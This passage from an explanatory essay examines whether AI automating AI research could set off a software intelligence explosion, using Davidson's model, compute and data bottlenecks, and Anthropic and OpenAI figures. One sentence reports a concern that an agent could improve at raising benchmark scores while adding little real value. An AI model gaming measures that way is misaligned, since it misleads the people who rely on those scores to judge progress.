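Davidson also built a spreadsheet model of the explosion itself. It begins when a developer has just finished a 100-day training run that produced an AI able to do all AI research. If AI research labour stayed at its initial level, software would double in about 35 days, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. Hardware stays fixed throughout the model.

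In the version without retraining, every improvement immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the version with retraining, half of the compute goes to training the AI continuously, and its productivity rises only as fast as the total effective compute used to train it so far.

If the pace of progress doubles after every three doublings, then without retraining each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first takes 1.2 months, the second takes 0.95 months, the third takes 0.76 months, and even an infinite number of doublings would take slightly less than six months in total. The spreadsheet gives five months because the AI workforce is already growing during the first doubling. Real software would reach some limit first, so the result is best read as the time until progress becomes extremely fast.

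| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining slows the feedback loop most at the start. In one example, the AI has already trained for 100 days, so new training adds little at first. Its total effective training is 1.6 times the original amount after 60 days and 2.5 times after 100 days. After 200 days, when the algorithms are far more efficient, the total is 13 times the original.

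Retraining adds 20% to the time in the first calculation but more than triples it in the spreadsheet because the two rest on different assumptions. In the first, developers gradually shorten their training runs as software progress speeds up. In the spreadsheet, software progress is already ten times faster while a training run still takes 100 days. Gradual automation of research would look more like the first calculation, and a sudden breakthrough more like the spreadsheet. The delay in the spreadsheet's 30-day column is mostly about twofold, which supports this explanation.

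A later model gives an even smaller effect of retraining. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran many simulations with different assumptions. The chance of fitting at least three years of ordinary AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. The one-point difference may be noise, but retraining could also raise the chance slightly, because in this model progress slows more gradually with retraining.

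Acceleration is also gentler in the later model because adding AI researchers brings diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden quote a rough median of five software doublings before the pace doubles, but their median values imply about 20, in which case one extra doubling makes little difference.

Davidson thinks the version without retraining suits better prompts, tools and agents, as well as quantization and "perhaps also fine-tuning". The "perhaps" matters more now, because a fine-tuning run of a few hours fits this version well, but a 21-day RL run is closer to the 30-day column.

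He also gives both versions the same returns to research. The five-month result therefore depends on prompts, scaffolds and quantization being able to keep improving for as long as software in general, with no new base model. If those gains run out, the column without retraining applies only to the first few doublings.

### How far fixed weights can go

The gains from some of these methods run out. Going from 16 bits to 4 halves the memory for a model's weights twice. Going to 1 bit would halve it only twice more, and accuracy usually collapses before that. Progress from the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar searches has so far looked more like a plateau than compounding growth, and the RL runs of Khatri and colleagues approached a ceiling that depended on the base model and the training recipe.

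OpenAI's models give a rough idea of how much one base model can improve after pretraining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take each doubling of training compute to add about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the rise of almost 22 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is equivalent to nearly five doublings. On Davidson's median estimate, that would be enough to double the pace of progress once.

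Progress then slowed, which fits a large, temporary gain better than one that continues indefinitely. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the models share a base, and some of the gain came from using much more compute for RL rather than from software progress.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI-assisted research to produce such "growth spurts". Suppose a developer's costs are split evenly between two steps, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total by 45%, and even making it free cuts the total by only 50%. Some steps also have their own limits. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its peak speed can become at most twice as fast.

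They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in inference and elicitation, and least with new model architectures. If so, AI would most speed up work that tends to have limited total gains.

Eth and Davidson reply that if training becomes a bottleneck, developers will have a strong incentive to work around it. Scaffolds, prompts and short fine-tuning runs might sustain progress, and researchers might find new ways to modify existing models. They accept that all of these could fail. Nobody has shown that improvements to a fixed base model can continue through the dozens of doublings that an explosion would involve.

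The two loops can also work together. Fast methods could improve a system for a few weeks, and the improved system could then help design the next base model, which the fast methods would improve in turn. The loop could then continue without endless gains from any one base model. But if each base model allowed only three doublings, a developer that wanted thirty would need ten base models, and the length of a training run would matter again.

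### Compute for experiments

Software has improved while available compute has grown quickly. Perhaps researchers made so much progress because they could run more and larger experiments every year. If hardware stayed fixed, millions of AI researchers might have too few chips to test their ideas.

Eth and Davidson have several answers. With more efficient algorithms, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, find bugs before starting and stop a run once the result is clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. Research could also shift towards fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, which Eth and Davidson expected to need relatively little compute.

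That last answer was more convincing in March 2025, before Cursor reported using more compute for later training than pretraining had taken. Short RL experiments can also give misleading results, as Khatri and colleagues found. Even scaffolds can be expensive to test, as they were for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Eth and Davidson change their estimate in response to the objection. They start with estimates of r such as Epoch AI's for image recognition, which is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise it because training efficiency leaves out new capabilities and post-training enhancements, and reach a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Progress slows down if r is below 1, so this adjustment makes acceleration uncertain rather than probable.

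The adjustment for post-training enhancements may also be too large. Eth and Davidson suggest that these enhancements and other gains that multiply with better training algorithms could raise r by up to a factor of two. But r describes continuing progress, and a one-off gain from a better scaffold improves software without making the next doubling any easier to achieve.

A related problem is that some algorithms help more at large scale, as the Transformer does compared with the older LSTM. If many improvements work like this, researchers with a fixed amount of compute would soon use up those that help at that scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that this could plausibly block an explosion. For example, if software progress were half as fast with constant training compute, Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r would fall from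 1.2 to 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest in an appendix that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more compute every year. With fixed hardware, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it. Past data can't show how many they would find, because no frontier developer has worked for long without growing compute.

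### Whether AI can make its own data

Training also needs data, and Forethought's September 2026 article mainly addresses the objection that this could limit an explosion. It argues that an explosion wouldn't need ever more data, because better software, by definition, gets the same capabilities from less compute and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is a more serious problem. Developers now improve it by filtering text, paying experts for demonstrations and building RL environments (simulated tasks with a way to score the result) from software that people have written. These methods all draw on knowledge that people already have. An AI that is better than the best human researchers would have to create better examples itself.

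Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". Models are good at working with the Transformer because people have written millions of articles, answers and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such body of text will exist, so the next AI might be worse at working with the new design than its predecessor was with the old one. Developers could use AI to generate many varied examples, but that takes compute and may work less well than human writing.

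Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive steps would otherwise take 8, 6 and 4.5 months. If the lack of human data makes each one 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, so each step is still shorter than the last.

This works only if the handicap stays about the same. If it grew by 40% from one step to the next, the steps would take 12, 12.6 and 13.2 months, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought's reason to expect a constant handicap is that every new paradigm arrives without a body of human writing. That is plausible, but later paradigms might be further from anything people have written about. Forethought thinks data problems are unlikely to more than double the length of an explosion.

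Sceptics expect problems to start earlier, when AI first has to learn how to do research. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, who points out that much of what AI developers know is unwritten. Recording experts at work would take months, the first attempt would probably fail, and such delays could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds RL environments for AI developers, says a shortage of human experts limits how fast it can build good ones.

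Forethought partly agrees with them. It thinks the need for data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how well RL on one kind of task carries over to others. This matters especially for methods that keep the base model, because RL environments are the main input to large post-training gains. A developer can train on new environments without waiting for a new base model, but it still has to wait for people to build the environments.

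### How strong the loop is now

All of Davidson's estimates above assume that AI already does all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is that the partial automation of 2026 is not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up with no growth in compute or human labour.

Algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year, so r is taken to be 1. With r = 1, each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last, so each doubling has to make AI useful enough to double research output. A doubling adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

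To estimate the actual figure, they compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code. Studies from that time found no clear productivity gain from AI. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research productivity by about 48%, less than the required 100%.

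Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the survey figure is probably too high. It comes from the engineers' own impressions, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor if they still have to wait for experiments. If the true figure is lower, the feedback loop is weaker.

But another of their assumptions could make the loop seem weaker than it is. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers pretraining only. They also cite Ho's estimate of tenfold a year for all software progress, which includes post-training. With research effort still tripling each year, that would raise r to about 2.1. Each doubling would need 39% more research than the last, so a 48% rise in productivity per doubling would be enough for acceleration. If the engineers' true gain was twofold, however, productivity would rise by only about 22% per doubling, and the loop would again be too weak to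 accelerate.

So the conclusion depends heavily on how much post-training adds each year, which is one of the least certain numbers. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run many coding agents, which would lower r.

Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also warn that AI might rapidly improve at optimizing algorithms, where a program can check the result, without improving as much at other work. An agent that gets better at raising benchmark scores could speed up the next round of benchmark gains while adding little that users notice.

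### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test for recursive self-improvement. A system shows "recursive gain" if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Recursive self-improvement requires this to continue from each system to the next. AI companies mostly publish figures on how much work AI does instead.

Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rates its work on Epoch AI's six-level scale, using Slack messages and other internal records. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, AI at least collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic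 found no area where Claude works fully autonomously.

Claude's share of the work has risen fast, but a share of 26% is compatible with a modest speed-up. If that share took people no time, and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to supervise Claude and wait for experiments.

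The figures are Anthropic's own. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company cites the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The index doesn't separate work on new base models from work on post-training, so it can't be used to tell which of the two loops AI is speeding up.

Anthropic's other figures vary widely depending on what is measured. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The engineers themselves estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. In a METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, the self-reported gain was between 1.4-fold and twofold. The surveys covered different people, but an eightfold rise in code doesn't establish an eightfold rise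 in research.

Evidence about research judgement is more relevant to Davidson's scenario, in which AI also decides what to try. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it takes direct evidence from inside AI companies. That is a fair point, but outsiders then have to rely on the company's choice of decisions and judges.

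Faster progress in AI capabilities isn't good evidence for the loop either, at least so far. Epoch AI dates the acceleration it found to 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code, so coding agents of that kind can't have started the acceleration, though they may have helped sustain it.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute that agents used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the starting share. If the share grew from 0.01% to 1%, agents still used very little of the compute, but if it grew from 0.5% to 50%, they used half of the compute that experiments also need. Like this compute, AI research labour is an input in Davidson's model, where progress accelerates only if each doubling of software takes less time than the last.
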